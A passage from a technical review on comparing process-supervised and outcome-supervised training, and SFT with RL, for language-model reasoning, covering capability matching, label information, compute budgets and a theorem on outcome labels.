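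Majority voting closes the gap because it helps the SFT model more. If a model gives the right answer in 40 per cent of its attempts and spreads the rest over many wrong answers, the right answer will usually win the vote. RL on final answers makes the right answer more likely in a single attempt, which helps less with a vote over 96 attempts.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan et al., 2025) reports a similar discrepancy. Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained by SFT on a collection of reasoning solutions and then by RL on mathematics. When a familiar problem counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, the model solved 62.5 per cent before RL and 62.9 per cent after it. But its average accuracy per attempt on these problems rose from 37.8 to 43.2 per cent, and its average score on other benchmarks rose from 51.1 to 54.6. A researcher who matched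 the models on the first measure would conclude that RL improved generalization at equal capability, while one who used the second would conclude that the models were not equally capable.

Using the same decoding method for the in-distribution and transfer tests avoids the worst of this problem, but it doesn't show which measure best represents capability. A result that holds under several measures is more convincing than one that appears only when the models are matched on a particular measure.

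### Matching on purpose

A researcher can plan for a match in three main ways. The simplest is to save checkpoints (copies of a model at different points in training) and compare the ones that have equal in-distribution accuracy. Another is to stop each training run when it reaches a target in-distribution accuracy. The third is to test every checkpoint on both familiar and unfamiliar problems and plot transfer accuracy against in-distribution accuracy. Each supervision method then produces a curve, and the researcher can compare the curves at every level of in-distribution accuracy that both methods reach.

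Several recent studies use such designs to compare SFT with RL. They are useful analogies but don't test human-endorsed steps, because the researchers often take the SFT solutions from another language model and keep only those with correct answers.

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) selected checkpoints by how many of 64 competitive programming training problems a model could solve. They then changed the problems in stages. A model first had to write its solution in C++ instead of Python, then solve the same problem with a new story around it, then a different problem of the same type, and finally an unrelated one. They argue that comparing models only at the end of training would mix up how much a method memorizes with how far that knowledge transfers.

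The C++ results show why one matched pair isn't enough. When both models solved about 40 per cent of the training problems, SFT led RL by 0.41 to 0.34. At about 70 per cent, RL led by 0.63 to 0.44. SFT's score hardly changed over this range, while RL's nearly doubled. SFT's early lead amounts to only four or five problems and may be noise, but a researcher who had tested only that pair would have missed RL's later advantage.

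However, Zhang and colleagues matched the models on training problems, whereas in-distribution accuracy is measured on held-out ones. The closest measure in their test is the score on unrelated programming problems. Of the models matched at 70 per cent, the RL model scored 0.34 on these and the SFT model 0.20, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model. The RL model was therefore better at programming, which may also explain part of its lead in C++.

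### Ways a match can mislead

Suppose an outcome-supervised model levels off at 70 per cent accuracy after long training, while a process-supervised model passes 70 per cent early on its way to 85. Matching them at 70 per cent means comparing a finished model with an unfinished one. The unfinished model may still be changing how it writes and may have habits that further training would remove.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that testing a model too early in training can make a method look worse than it is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 long mathematical solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved substantially at mathematics, but its scores on other subjects had risen little or fallen. After eight passes, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 per cent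 before training to 63.3 per cent, and its coding score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1. The weakest scores tended to coincide with the longest answers, so unusually long answers may be a sign that a model needs more training.

When Ren and colleagues trained for 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, performance eventually fell on both mathematics and other subjects. A single run can therefore reach the same in-distribution accuracy twice, once while improving and once while getting worse, and the two checkpoints may transfer differently. Earlier stages of training can also matter. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that RL generalized poorly from an early SFT checkpoint and much better from a later one.

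Matching on a noisy score creates another problem, regression to the mean. Suppose process-supervised runs have a true average accuracy of 80 per cent and outcome-supervised runs 74. The true accuracies within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a test of about 200 problems adds a measurement error of 3. A researcher finds one run of each type that scores 77 and treats them as equal. But the process-supervised run probably scored below its true accuracy, and the outcome-supervised run above it. If the errors and true accuracies follow normal distributions, the expected true accuracies are about 79 and 75. We would then expect the process-supervised model to do better on unfamiliar problems even if step labels had no direct effect on generalization. Testing the same pair again on new in-distribution problems would reveal the mismatch.

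Accuracy ceilings also hide differences between models. Ren and colleagues compared three training schedules with the same number of steps but different numbers of solutions and passes through them.

| Schedule | MATH500 | AIME24 | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 solutions, 8 passes | 95.1% | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| 2,500 solutions, 8 passes | 94.9% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 solutions, 1 pass | 92.9% | 48.0% | 46.8% |

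The three models score within about two points of each other on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, but up to 18 points apart on AIME24, a harder competition. They were therefore far from equal in mathematics, and someone who matched them only on MATH500 might mistake their 16-point gap in science for a difference in generalization at equal capability. The type of supervision can't explain the gap, because all three learned from the same kind of solution.

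Two models with exactly the same accuracy on a suitable test can still have different skills. For example, on a test of 50 arithmetic and 50 geometry problems, two models might each solve 70. One solves all 50 arithmetic problems and 20 in geometry, while the other solves 35 of each. If the transfer test is four-fifths geometry and its problems are no harder, the first model should score 52 per cent and the second 70. The 18-point gap would come entirely from differences in skill that were not visible in the in-distribution average.

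Researchers can check whether two models solve the same problems by counting the problems that only one of them solves. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports these counts for two models that had the same RL training after SFT on either diverse or similar solutions. The model trained on diverse solutions solved 1,133 problems that the other missed, and missed only 53 that the other solved, so it could do nearly everything the other could and much more. Two models with equal accuracy would have equal counts, but these could be 10 each or 600 each, and at 600 the models would have rather different abilities.

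Equal accuracy on familiar problems can also hide differences in how models spread probability over possible answers. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that SFT and RL can both reach high accuracy on the training problems, while RL learns a more balanced distribution over answers. According to the paper, this balance helps on unfamiliar prompts.

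### When the checkpoint or learning rate decides the winner

According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), SFT for reasoning is highly sensitive to training length, checkpoint choice and learning rate. These choices can reverse the result of a comparison with RL.

Jin and colleagues tested the popular claim that SFT memorizes while RL generalizes. One of their tasks was a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the transfer test. The model after RL did better on the new rules than the last SFT checkpoint, consistent with the claim. However, an earlier SFT checkpoint had usually done at least as well as the RL model. In-distribution accuracy kept rising after transfer peaked, so it could not be used to detect that transfer was getting worse.

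The early checkpoint was much less accurate on the original rules, so this comparison is not at equal accuracy. But Jin and colleagues also report results for one model at 16 SFT checkpoints and after RL from each, and these include pairs whose in-distribution accuracy differs by less than half a point.

| In-distribution accuracy | Transfer, SFT only | Transfer, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|
| About 33% | 16.7% | 13.3% or 18.4% |
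| About 48% | 12.0% | 19.7% |
| About 60% | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| 67.5% | 12.8% | 7.7% |

At 48 per cent in-distribution accuracy, RL's transfer score is nearly eight points higher than SFT's, but at 60 per cent it is about six points lower. Two RL models have 33 per cent accuracy, and one transfers worse than SFT while the other transfers better, although they differ only in the SFT checkpoint from which RL began. Each transfer score comes from 234 problems, so the standard error of a difference is about three points, and with this many possible pairs some large gaps will arise by chance. The pairs therefore don't establish that which method transfers better depends on accuracy, but a researcher with only one pair could easily conclude that either method is better.

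The early peak has a similar weakness, because Jin and colleagues located it with the same transfer test they used to compare it with RL. In one run, transfer accuracy was 17.1 per cent at checkpoint 100, 17.5 at the supposed peak at checkpoint 140, and 15.0 at checkpoint 150. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the peak may be one of several similar checkpoints that happened to score highest by chance. It would probably score lower on a new set of transfer problems.

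In the test on broader benchmarks, the checkpoint that transfers best scores the same as the base model did before any SFT. On those benchmarks, the finding that RL rarely beats the best SFT checkpoint means only that RL didn't fully restore what SFT had damaged.

The training data can also change the result. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) used a similar card game and a box-pushing puzzle. When the training prompts varied and the demonstrations included reasoning steps, SFT matched or surpassed RL on both tasks.

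*Retaining by Doing* (2026), by Chen, Razin and colleagues, trained models on one task, such as following instructions or solving arithmetic puzzles, and measured how much accuracy they lost on others. Such forgetting is different from transferring a method of reasoning to new problems, but fair comparison poses the same difficulty. With a high learning rate, models trained with SFT on their own correct answers learned the new task well but forgot a lot. With a rate ten times lower, they forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. At the low rate, SFT therefore has no checkpoint to match with a model that has fully learned the task. A comparison that ignored this would make SFT look safer simply because it had learned less.

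Some of the models are close enough in accuracy to compare. On arithmetic puzzles, SFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.4 points, and a basic form of RL raised it by 11.9. On other tasks, the SFT model lost 29.2 points on average, while the RL model lost nothing. This looks like strong evidence for RL at equal accuracy.

Chen and colleagues then asked which part of RL was responsible. In a variant of SFT, the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass and trained on the correct ones. They trained it until its accuracy on the new task was about equal to that of ordinary SFT or higher, and it forgot little or nothing. Both kinds of SFT kept only answers that passed the same correctness check. The difference in forgetting came mainly from whether the model was learning from its own recent answers or from another model's.

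The matched models of Uesato and colleagues also learned from solutions with different sources. Their SFT model imitated solutions written by people, while the final-answer RL model learned from its own. Even a clear difference in transfer between them could therefore have come entirely from who wrote the solutions rather than from human endorsement of the steps.

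## What happens at equal labels and data?

A researcher can give both methods equal labels and data, instead of matching the finished models, and let each model become as capable as it can. Any difference in capability then counts as part of the result, so the comparison estimates the total effect of the type of supervision. Deciding what to make equal is difficult. It could be the number of problems, solutions or labels, the information in the labels, the annotators' hours or the money spent, and equalizing one usually leaves the others unequal.

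### Equal in which unit?

Suppose an annotator reads a ten-step solution and marks the first wrong step, or reports that there is none. There are eleven possible labels, so each carries at most log₂(11) ≈ 3.5 bits of information. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) A label that only says whether the final answer is right carries at most 1 bit.

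Labels carry less information when some values are more likely than others. Suppose each solution has ten steps and reaches the right answer exactly when all of them are sound, and the first error in a wrong solution is equally likely to be at any step. If a share p of solutions are right, an outcome label carries H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, and a first-error label carries H(p) + (1 − p) log₂(10) bits. The extra term is the information about where the first error is, which applies only to wrong solutions.

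| Share of solutions that are right | Outcome label | First-error label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.46 bits | 7.4 |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 2.66 bits | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.80 bits | 1.7 |

The advantage of step labels is therefore largest when the model usually fails. In PRM800K, 14.2 per cent of the solutions are correct, so an outcome label carries about 0.6 bits of information, and a dataset like this suits process supervision much better than outcome supervision.

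With the same number of solutions, process supervision provides more information. If half the solutions are correct, outcome supervision needs about 2,700 solutions to provide as many bits as 1,000 solutions with step labels. But the outcome-supervised model then also trains on more problems, or more ways of solving the same ones, so matching the bits may favour outcome supervision.

Counting labels favours outcome supervision even more. If annotators label every step up to the first error, a right ten-step solution yields ten labels and a wrong one yields 5.5 on average. When half the solutions are right, the overall average is 7.75, so 1,000 step-labelled solutions would use as many labels as 7,750 outcome-labelled ones.

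The label count also depends on how the researcher divides a solution into steps. Lee and colleagues divide at blank lines, so solutions with shorter paragraphs get more labels. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for models that use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Its annotators judged three parts of each step: the model's stated thought, the tool it chose and the input it gave the tool. Counting parts instead of steps triples the number of labels, although the annotator reads the same text. The annotators also rewrote each faulty part before the model continued, and each rewrite is a short demonstration that carries far more information than a mark of right or wrong.

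An equal budget can favour either side, as some invented prices show. In mathematics, suppose an annotator charges $2 to find the first error in a solution, and a computer can generate a solution and check its answer for 1 cent. Then $2,000 buys 1,000 solutions with step labels or 200,000 with outcome labels. In law, no program can check whether a conclusion is right. Suppose a lawyer charges $10 to find the first error in an argument and $8 to judge only its conclusion, because both tasks require reading most of the argument. Then $10,000 buys 1,000 arguments with step labels or 1,250 with outcome labels.

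| What is equal | Outcome-labelled solutions for every 1,000 step-labelled ones |
|---|---|
| Solutions | 1,000 |
| Money, in the law example | 1,250 |
| Bits, if half are right | about 2,700 |
| Labels, if half are right | 7,750 |
| Money, in the mathematics example | 200,000 |

The last figure exaggerates the advantage, because 200,000 solutions to a limited set of problems will often repeat each other. Annotator hours would exaggerate it further, since an automatic answer check takes none. (Machine-made step labels take none either, but they need computing power.)

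What to hold equal depends on the question. A developer with a fixed budget should equalize spending. A researcher who wants to know whether locating errors helps should use the same solutions for both methods, so that only the labels differ. An advantage for step labels with equal bits of label information would be more surprising than an advantage in either of those comparisons, because it would suggest that information about steps is more useful than the same amount about answers.

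### One experiment, several matching rules

Hou, Zhang and colleagues show in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the choice of unit can decide a comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems. In RL, the model generated eight rollouts per problem and received a reward for correct final answers. For SFT, either the larger Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained model generated up to 128 solutions per problem, and the team kept one correct solution if there was one.

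The team then tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems and twelve sets of general reasoning problems in subjects such as science, medicine and planning. The table gives average scores for SFT and RL models trained on the same problems. The last column leaves out MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and its extension MMLU-Pro+.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning | General reasoning without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
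|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.7 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 50.9 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions | 51.3 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 50.3 | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on a 70/30 mix of the two | 51.9 | 40.1 | 44.5 |

The trained models score within two points of each other in mathematics, so they are also roughly matched on in-distribution accuracy. But RL scores almost four points higher than the best SFT model in general reasoning. From these results alone, a researcher could report that RL generalizes better when problems and accuracy are equal.

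However, RL had used eight rollouts per problem and SFT only one. Hou and colleagues therefore built larger and smaller SFT datasets, each matching a different quantity in the RL run. The results below are for solutions written by the RL model.

| What SFT and RL have in common | SFT examples | SFT's general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 14,512 | 38.7, against 43.8 for RL |
| Problems solved at least once during RL | 10,020 | better than with equal problems |
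| Number of correct rollouts per problem | 39,623 | slightly below RL |
| Number of all rollouts per problem | 138,264 | 43.7, against 43.8 for RL |

Matching the correct rollouts nearly closed the gap, and matching all rollouts closed it. SFT did better when trained only on solvable problems, even though this left it with fewer examples. The researchers suggest that learning from problems the RL run couldn't solve may harm generalization. Their version of RL compares each rollout's reward with the average for the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem when all eight rollouts fail. When both methods were given the same problems, SFT therefore learned from some hard ones that RL learned nothing from.

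The improvement seems to depend more on the number of different solutions than on the number of training steps. A model trained for three passes on the 39,623 correct solutions processed nearly as many examples as the largest dataset contains, but its general reasoning was worse. The paper's explanation is that larger datasets include more of the rarer solution methods.

The largest dataset also included 98,641 solutions with wrong final answers, and SFT imitated these in full. Most of them were sound for much of their length. Two language models judged samples of 10,000 from each source and rated the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91 and 82 per cent of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones gave a general-reasoning score of 43.4 instead of 43.7. A filter that keeps only right answers would have discarded many good steps along with the errors,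 which step labels could in principle avoid.

Equal rollouts did not close the gap between SFT and RL for every source of data. With solutions from Qwen3-14B, SFT reached 36.7, about seven points below RL. At least at this scale, four or eight times as much data therefore can't compensate for which model generated it. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT scored 42.1 with the RL model's solutions and 39.7 with Qwen3-14B's, compared with 42.5 for RL.

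Hou and colleagues go further and claim that SFT can generalize better than RL. The model trained on their best dataset, with 90 per cent of its solutions from the RL model and 10 per cent from Qwen3-14B, scored 44.4, compared with 43.8 for RL. The standard error of that difference is about 0.6, which accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. They also tested several mixtures and then picked the best. The results therefore support a tie better than a win for SFT.

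A more basic objection is that even the tie may not be a result about supervision. The SFT model that equalled RL was trained on solutions written by the RL model, so it may have copied what outcome supervision had already taught. The paper anticipates this and argues that its method isn't ordinary distillation (training one model to reproduce another's behaviour on a task), because the team controlled the mix of solutions and tested on subjects outside mathematics. That is a fair defence of the terminology, but the data would still not have existed without the RL run. The tie shows that imitation can pass on what a model learned through RL, but not that a model trained by imitation would have learned it without RL.

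Matching the number of rollouts also leaves other differences between SFT and RL. SFT has a target for every token, while RL gets one reward for the whole rollout, so SFT receives far more information per rollout. Producing the SFT data could also take up to 128 attempts per problem, or about 2.2 million in total, but only the selected solutions count towards the matched number.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the safety claim, because no person endorsed the steps that SFT imitated. It is strong evidence that the choice of matching rule affects the result, though, because with the same models and problems, RL leads by five points under one reasonable rule and ties under another.

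### Scores below chance

Some models scored close to zero on the two MMLU-Pro tests. MMLU-Pro usually offers ten possible answers, so guessing should score about 10 per cent. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro+. The model trained with RL scored 45.7 and 31.8 per cent.

A model that knew nothing would score above 1 per cent by guessing, so it's more likely that the scoring program couldn't read the model's answers. The model may have written its final answer in the format of a mathematics problem, or run out of space before giving one. It could also have chosen wrong options systematically. The published scores aren't enough to tell which happened, but the answer format is the first thing to check.

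These two tests account for over 70 per cent of the gap between RL and either SFT model trained on a single source with equal problems. On the other ten tests, SFT on the RL model's solutions is only 1.6 points behind RL, and the 70/30 mix, also trained on equal problems, is 0.2 points behind.

The same problem may affect the improvement from matching all rollouts. If the larger dataset had only restored the two MMLU-Pro scores to RL's level, SFT's average would have risen by 3.7 points instead of 5.0. In that case, much of the extra data's benefit would have come from learning to give readable answers, which developers also care about, rather than from learning to reason about new subjects.

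Researchers can easily check this by counting the responses from which the program extracts no answer and having a person or another model grade a sample of them. Nath and colleagues, for example, have GPT-4 Turbo compare each response on their benchmark with the reference answer and accept correct answers with bad formatting. They also let a model try again, up to three times, if their program can't read a final answer in its response.

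### Reward models trained on the same solutions

Comparisons of reward models can come closer to changing only the labels. OpenAI's small-scale experiment in mathematics was one such comparison, and it found an advantage for step labels. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison across 14 subject areas and got a different result.

The researchers trained their standard ORM and PRM on the same solutions to MMLU-Pro questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 solutions to each training question, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps. The researchers then used each reward model to choose among solutions from five language models, and the ORM and PRM performed about equally well. The results were similar when they built the reward models on two other base models, and adjusting the PRM's training settings made little difference.

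Comparing the two methods on the same number of solutions should favour process supervision, so a tie is rather poor evidence for step labels. The tie may be due to noise in the machine-made labels, or to the fact that a first-error label doesn't always include the information in an outcome label. The calculation in bits was based on the assumption that a solution succeeds exactly when all its steps are sound, but 15.3 per cent of the solutions in ProcessBench contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. A standard PRM trains only on the steps up to the first error, so its training labels don't show that such a solution succeeds.

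The ORMs did better than the PRMs at recognizing that these solutions had right answers. When the base model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the ORMs improved at this while the PRMs got worse. Lee and colleagues describe the solutions as recoveries, where a model corrects its own mistake. But some may be right by luck, like the solution about Tyrion's masks. A PRM that rejects a lucky answer is working as intended, even though a test that scores only final answers counts the rejection as a failure.

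Solution length may also matter. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in a PRM's log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a limit that doesn't depend on length. This is easiest to see when the step scores are multiplied, because their logarithms then add. If each step adds an independent error with variance 0.01 to the log score, the total variance is 0.1 after ten steps and 0.4 after forty. An ORM gives each solution only one score, so it has no step errors to add up.

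Experimental support for this is mixed. The researchers compared each subject's average number of steps with a reward model's improvement over majority voting. The correlation was −0.06 for the standard PRM and 0.32 for the standard ORM. With 14 subjects, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 could easily be chance. Only the PRM that writes out its checks showed a clear correlation, at −0.61.

The filter on written checks also left that PRM with a smaller training set than the matching ORM, but this probably doesn't fully explain its poor results. When Lee and colleagues relaxed the filter or improved the labels, more checks passed but performance didn't improve. In mathematics, the ORM was still slightly ahead even though the training sets were almost equal in size (34,286 checks for the ORM and 35,666 for the PRM).

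The standard PRM beat the standard ORM in mathematics, but the shared data may have helped it. Both learned from PRM800K, whose creators chose most of the solutions to be informative for a PRM. If the training set kept the original balance, most of the ORM's labels were "wrong". The smaller ORM did worse than majority voting, which suggests it learned little of use. Training on the same solutions removes one difference between the methods, but the comparison isn't neutral if those solutions were selected for one of them.

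Lee and colleagues also trained each reward model on one subject at a time, which gave it much less data. Both standard models became much worse, and the ORM declined slightly more than the PRM. This is consistent with step labels being most useful when solutions are scarce. But the single-subject training problems were also less varied, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of having less data.

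Process supervision compares more favourably in tool use. Nath and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on synthetic data and tested them on ToolComp's 485 tasks, which have human-checked prompts and final answers. They measured how often each reward model's top-ranked response was correct. The PRM improved on the ORM by 19 per cent when ranking a base model's responses and by 11 per cent when ranking a fine-tuned model's.

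Nath and colleagues conclude that PRMs "generalize significantly better than ORMs". Their result shows that what the PRM learned from synthetic data works on human-checked tasks, but like OpenAI's results on the AP exams, it doesn't separate better generalization from greater capability.

The tasks may also explain part of the contrast with Lee and colleagues' results. A ToolComp task requires a chain of tool calls in which later calls depend on earlier results, and each step has a definite form that a labeller can check. In a legal or historical argument, it is less clear where one step ends and the next begins. The two experiments also differ in their models and labels, so this is only a plausible explanation.

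### A theorem about outcome labels

Experiments with particular models can't show whether outcome labels are inherently harder to learn from. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that, under an assumption about the data, a learner with outcome labels needs at most a polynomial factor more data than one with step labels, meaning a fixed power of the number of steps, such as its cube.

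For each solution, the learner receives only the sum of the true step rewards as a label. From a set of possible reward functions that must include the true one, it selects the function whose totals best fit the labels. It can then use that function to assign a reward to every step and apply any method designed for process supervision.

The theorem limits how wrong these rewards can be when a new policy writes the solutions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the new policy's average total reward is at most a constant times

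H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled solutions and |R| is the number of reward functions considered. C measures coverage. Each situation and possible next step has a ratio of how often the new policy takes that step there to how often the policy that produced the data did. C is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy often does something that is rare in the data, C is large and the guarantee is weak.

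To see why the assumption matters, suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. The old policy chose at random, while the new one always takes the first option. The new policy takes each of its steps twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But it produces its whole sequence 1,024 times as often, because the old policy produced that sequence only once in 2¹⁰ attempts on average. The theorem shows that data covering the individual steps are enough, even though each outcome label describes a whole sequence.

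If a learned reward gives accurate totals, its errors before and after each common situation must be nearly constant across solutions. Errors can cancel within one solution, as when the reward is 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at another. But the proof relies on many solutions passing through the same situation and continuing in different ways. In this setting, what happens after a situation doesn't depend on how the policy got there. If the error before that point varied between solutions, the later errors couldn't cancel it every time, and some totals would be noticeably wrong.

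Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from limitations of the algorithms, because outcome labels aren't fundamentally harder to learn from. The theorem doesn't fully support that conclusion for short solutions. The amount of data in the guarantee grows with H³, which is 1,000 for ten steps, about the same as the 1,024 in the example. The benefit becomes clear only for longer solutions, such as those with forty steps, where H³ is 64,000 and the ratio for whole sequences is about a trillion. These are upper limits on the data needed, so actual requirements may be much lower. Still, a large practical advantage for step labels on ten-step problems wouldn't contradict the theorem.

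How a researcher converts outcomes into step rewards also matters. The Monte Carlo method rewards each step with the success rate of the continuations from it. The paper proves that adding up these rates can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose route A has a two-thirds chance of success whatever the second choice, while route B always succeeds if the model makes the right second choice. The policy that writes the continuations always makes the wrong second choice after B and fails. Route A earns 2/3 at each of its two steps, for a total of 4/3. Route B with the right second choice earns 0 and then 1, for a total of 1, so the method prefers A although B is better.

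Rewarding the change in the chance of success avoids this error. If the policy normally takes route A, its chance of success at the start is 2/3. Choosing A changes nothing and earns 0. Choosing B lowers the chance to 0, a change of −2/3, and the right second choice then raises it to 1. The total for B is 1/3, so B now correctly earns more than A. Both methods use the same outcome data, so equal labels don't guarantee that the labels are used equally well.

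The coverage assumption is hard to meet in language models. A model's situation at each token is the whole text so far, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same situation again. The paper notes that covering individual steps is then essentially the same as covering whole solutions. In the ten-step example, C would rise from 2 to 1,024. This weakens the guarantee for step labels too, so outcome labels remain comparable in theory, but mainly because neither kind of label has a useful guarantee.

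The theorem also doesn't cover transfer, because it allows the policy to change but not the kind of problem. If the training data contain only algebra and the test is in chemistry, the test includes situations that never occur in the data, so C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee for either type of label. Step labels could still teach a habit of checking that carries over to chemistry, or rules that work only in algebra.

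## What happens at equal compute?

Two methods that use the same labels can need very different amounts of compute. For example, when Hou and colleagues matched SFT and RL on rollouts, they did not count the compute used for the attempts they discarded. A comparison at equal compute, like one at equal labels, estimates a total effect.

### Where the compute goes

During reinforcement learning, a developer pays for sampling solutions, updating the policy and, if there is a reward model, scoring the solutions. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, write the total as

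C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward.

C_search is the compute used to generate rollouts, C_learning the compute used to update the policy, and C_reward the compute used to run the reward model. The formula leaves out the compute used to produce the step labels that trained the reward model, which may be large, and any compute the finished policy uses to search through many solutions per question.

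Researchers often count compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb, which *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) also uses, is that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. An update takes roughly three times as many operations per token, because the computer also has to calculate how to change each parameter.

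Suppose a 3-billion-parameter policy generates rollouts of 1,000 tokens and trains on each one once. One run scores the rollouts with an automatic answer check, and another uses a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Each run has a budget of 912,000 trillion operations.

| Cost per rollout, in trillions of operations | Answer check | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 6 | 6 |
| Updating | 18 | 18 |
| Scoring | almost 0 | 14 |
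| Total | 24 | 38 |
| Rollouts the budget buys | 38,000 | 24,000 |
| Share of compute spent on updates | 75% | 47% |

The run with the PRM trains on 14,000 fewer rollouts, so the PRM's feedback has to be good enough to make up for the difference.

Scoring appears to use less compute when researchers measure time instead of operations, because a model writes one token after another but can read a finished solution all at once. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) estimates that generating 92,160 mathematical solutions took 48 to 60 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while scoring them with a 7-billion-parameter PRM took 4 to 6. Matching on GPU-hours is therefore more favorable to process supervision than matching on operations.

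### Five rewards compared

Wilhelm and Kao trained Qwen2.5 policies on mathematics problems within three approximate compute bands. Like Hou and colleagues, they used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of RL that compares rollouts for the same problem. To save compute, they trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed.

With a 3-billion-parameter policy, they compared five rewards. One depended only on the final answer. A "structured" reward also depended on format, and a "dense" one gave partial credit for numerically close answers. The "proxy PRM" combined an easily computed process signal with the final answer. The fifth reward came from a real 7-billion-parameter PRM that scored the steps. They tested the policies on 250 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500, with one attempt per problem.

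| Reward | Best average accuracy | Share of compute for updates at the highest training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 70.8% | 72% |
| Structured | 69.8% | 72% |
| Dense | 70.2% | 72% |
| Proxy PRM | 70.8% | 45% |
| Real PRM | 71.4% | 44% |

The real PRM beat the final-answer reward by 0.6 points, which is three problems out of 500. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of nearly three. A paired analysis wouldn't make the gap significant. Even if the two policies had disagreed on only those three problems, the standard error would have been √3 ≈ 1.7 problems, and the gap would still have been less than two standard errors. Each accuracy also comes from the best of several settings, chosen on the same test problems. The results are compatible with no difference, but also with an advantage of several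 points for either reward.

The share of compute for updates differs much more clearly, but most of that difference may come from how compute is counted. In the invented example, the share also falls from 75 to 47 per cent because running the PRM adds to the total, although the policy learns from each rollout in the same way. Wilhelm and Kao warn that the lower share doesn't mean PRMs need less learning. The shares in the table are also those that gave the highest training reward, which each reward system defines differently. When Wilhelm and Kao chose settings by test accuracy instead, the setting with the most updates was best or joint best for every reward.

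It is also unclear how well the compute totals match. The published training schedules set the number of updates by the policy's size and the number of added weights, regardless of the reward. If the PRM runs followed these schedules, they had as many updates as the other runs but used about 1.6 times as much total compute, at the compute rates in the example. The comparison would then be closer to one at equal updates, which favours the PRM.

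Wilhelm and Kao also had the same judge score the reasoning of policies trained with three of the rewards. The policy trained with the dense reward scored highest, at 0.780, compared with 0.767 for the proxy PRM and 0.761 for the real one. The dense reward depends only on the answer and its format, so these scores are no evidence that rewarding steps produced sounder reasoning. The training and test problems were all mathematical, with no clear shift of domain, so the study can't show how any of the rewards affects generalization.

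### What a machine-made step label costs

C_reward covers running a PRM but not training it or producing its labels. Automatic step labels usually come from the Monte Carlo method, which samples several continuations from each step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes soft labels, which give the share of continuations that reach the right answer, from hard labels, which mark a step correct if any continuation does.

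Suppose a solution has ten steps of 100 tokens each, and labeling it requires eight continuations from each step. The last step needs none because it already contains the answer. Generating one continuation from each of the other nine steps takes 9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 45 steps, or 4,500 tokens. Generating eight from each takes 36,000 tokens to label a 1,000-token solution.

Longer solutions take disproportionately more compute. With twenty steps, the same method takes 152,000 tokens, over four times as many, because there are more starting points and more text to write from each. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of where solutions go wrong, also reports this quadratic growth. Estimating success along 1,610 solutions took about 4,047 GPU-hours, with roughly half a GPU-hour per solution for grade-school problems and seven and a half for problems from AIME 2025, a much harder competition.

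Even with this much compute, the labels are rough. If a step has a 50 per cent chance of leading to the right answer, a soft label from eight continuations has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and halving that takes four times as many continuations. With hard labels, more continuations also make a flawed step more likely to be labelled correct. If the model recovers from an error 20 per cent of the time, the step is labelled correct 20 per cent of the time with one continuation and 83 per cent of the time with eight.

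*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) describes a labelling method that uses less compute. It measures how much a step raises a model's probability of giving the right answer, compared with its probability of giving several wrong ones. The model only has to read the step and the candidate answers, without generating continuations. The researchers measured the compute needed to label 10,000 solutions and tested the resulting PRMs on finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions.

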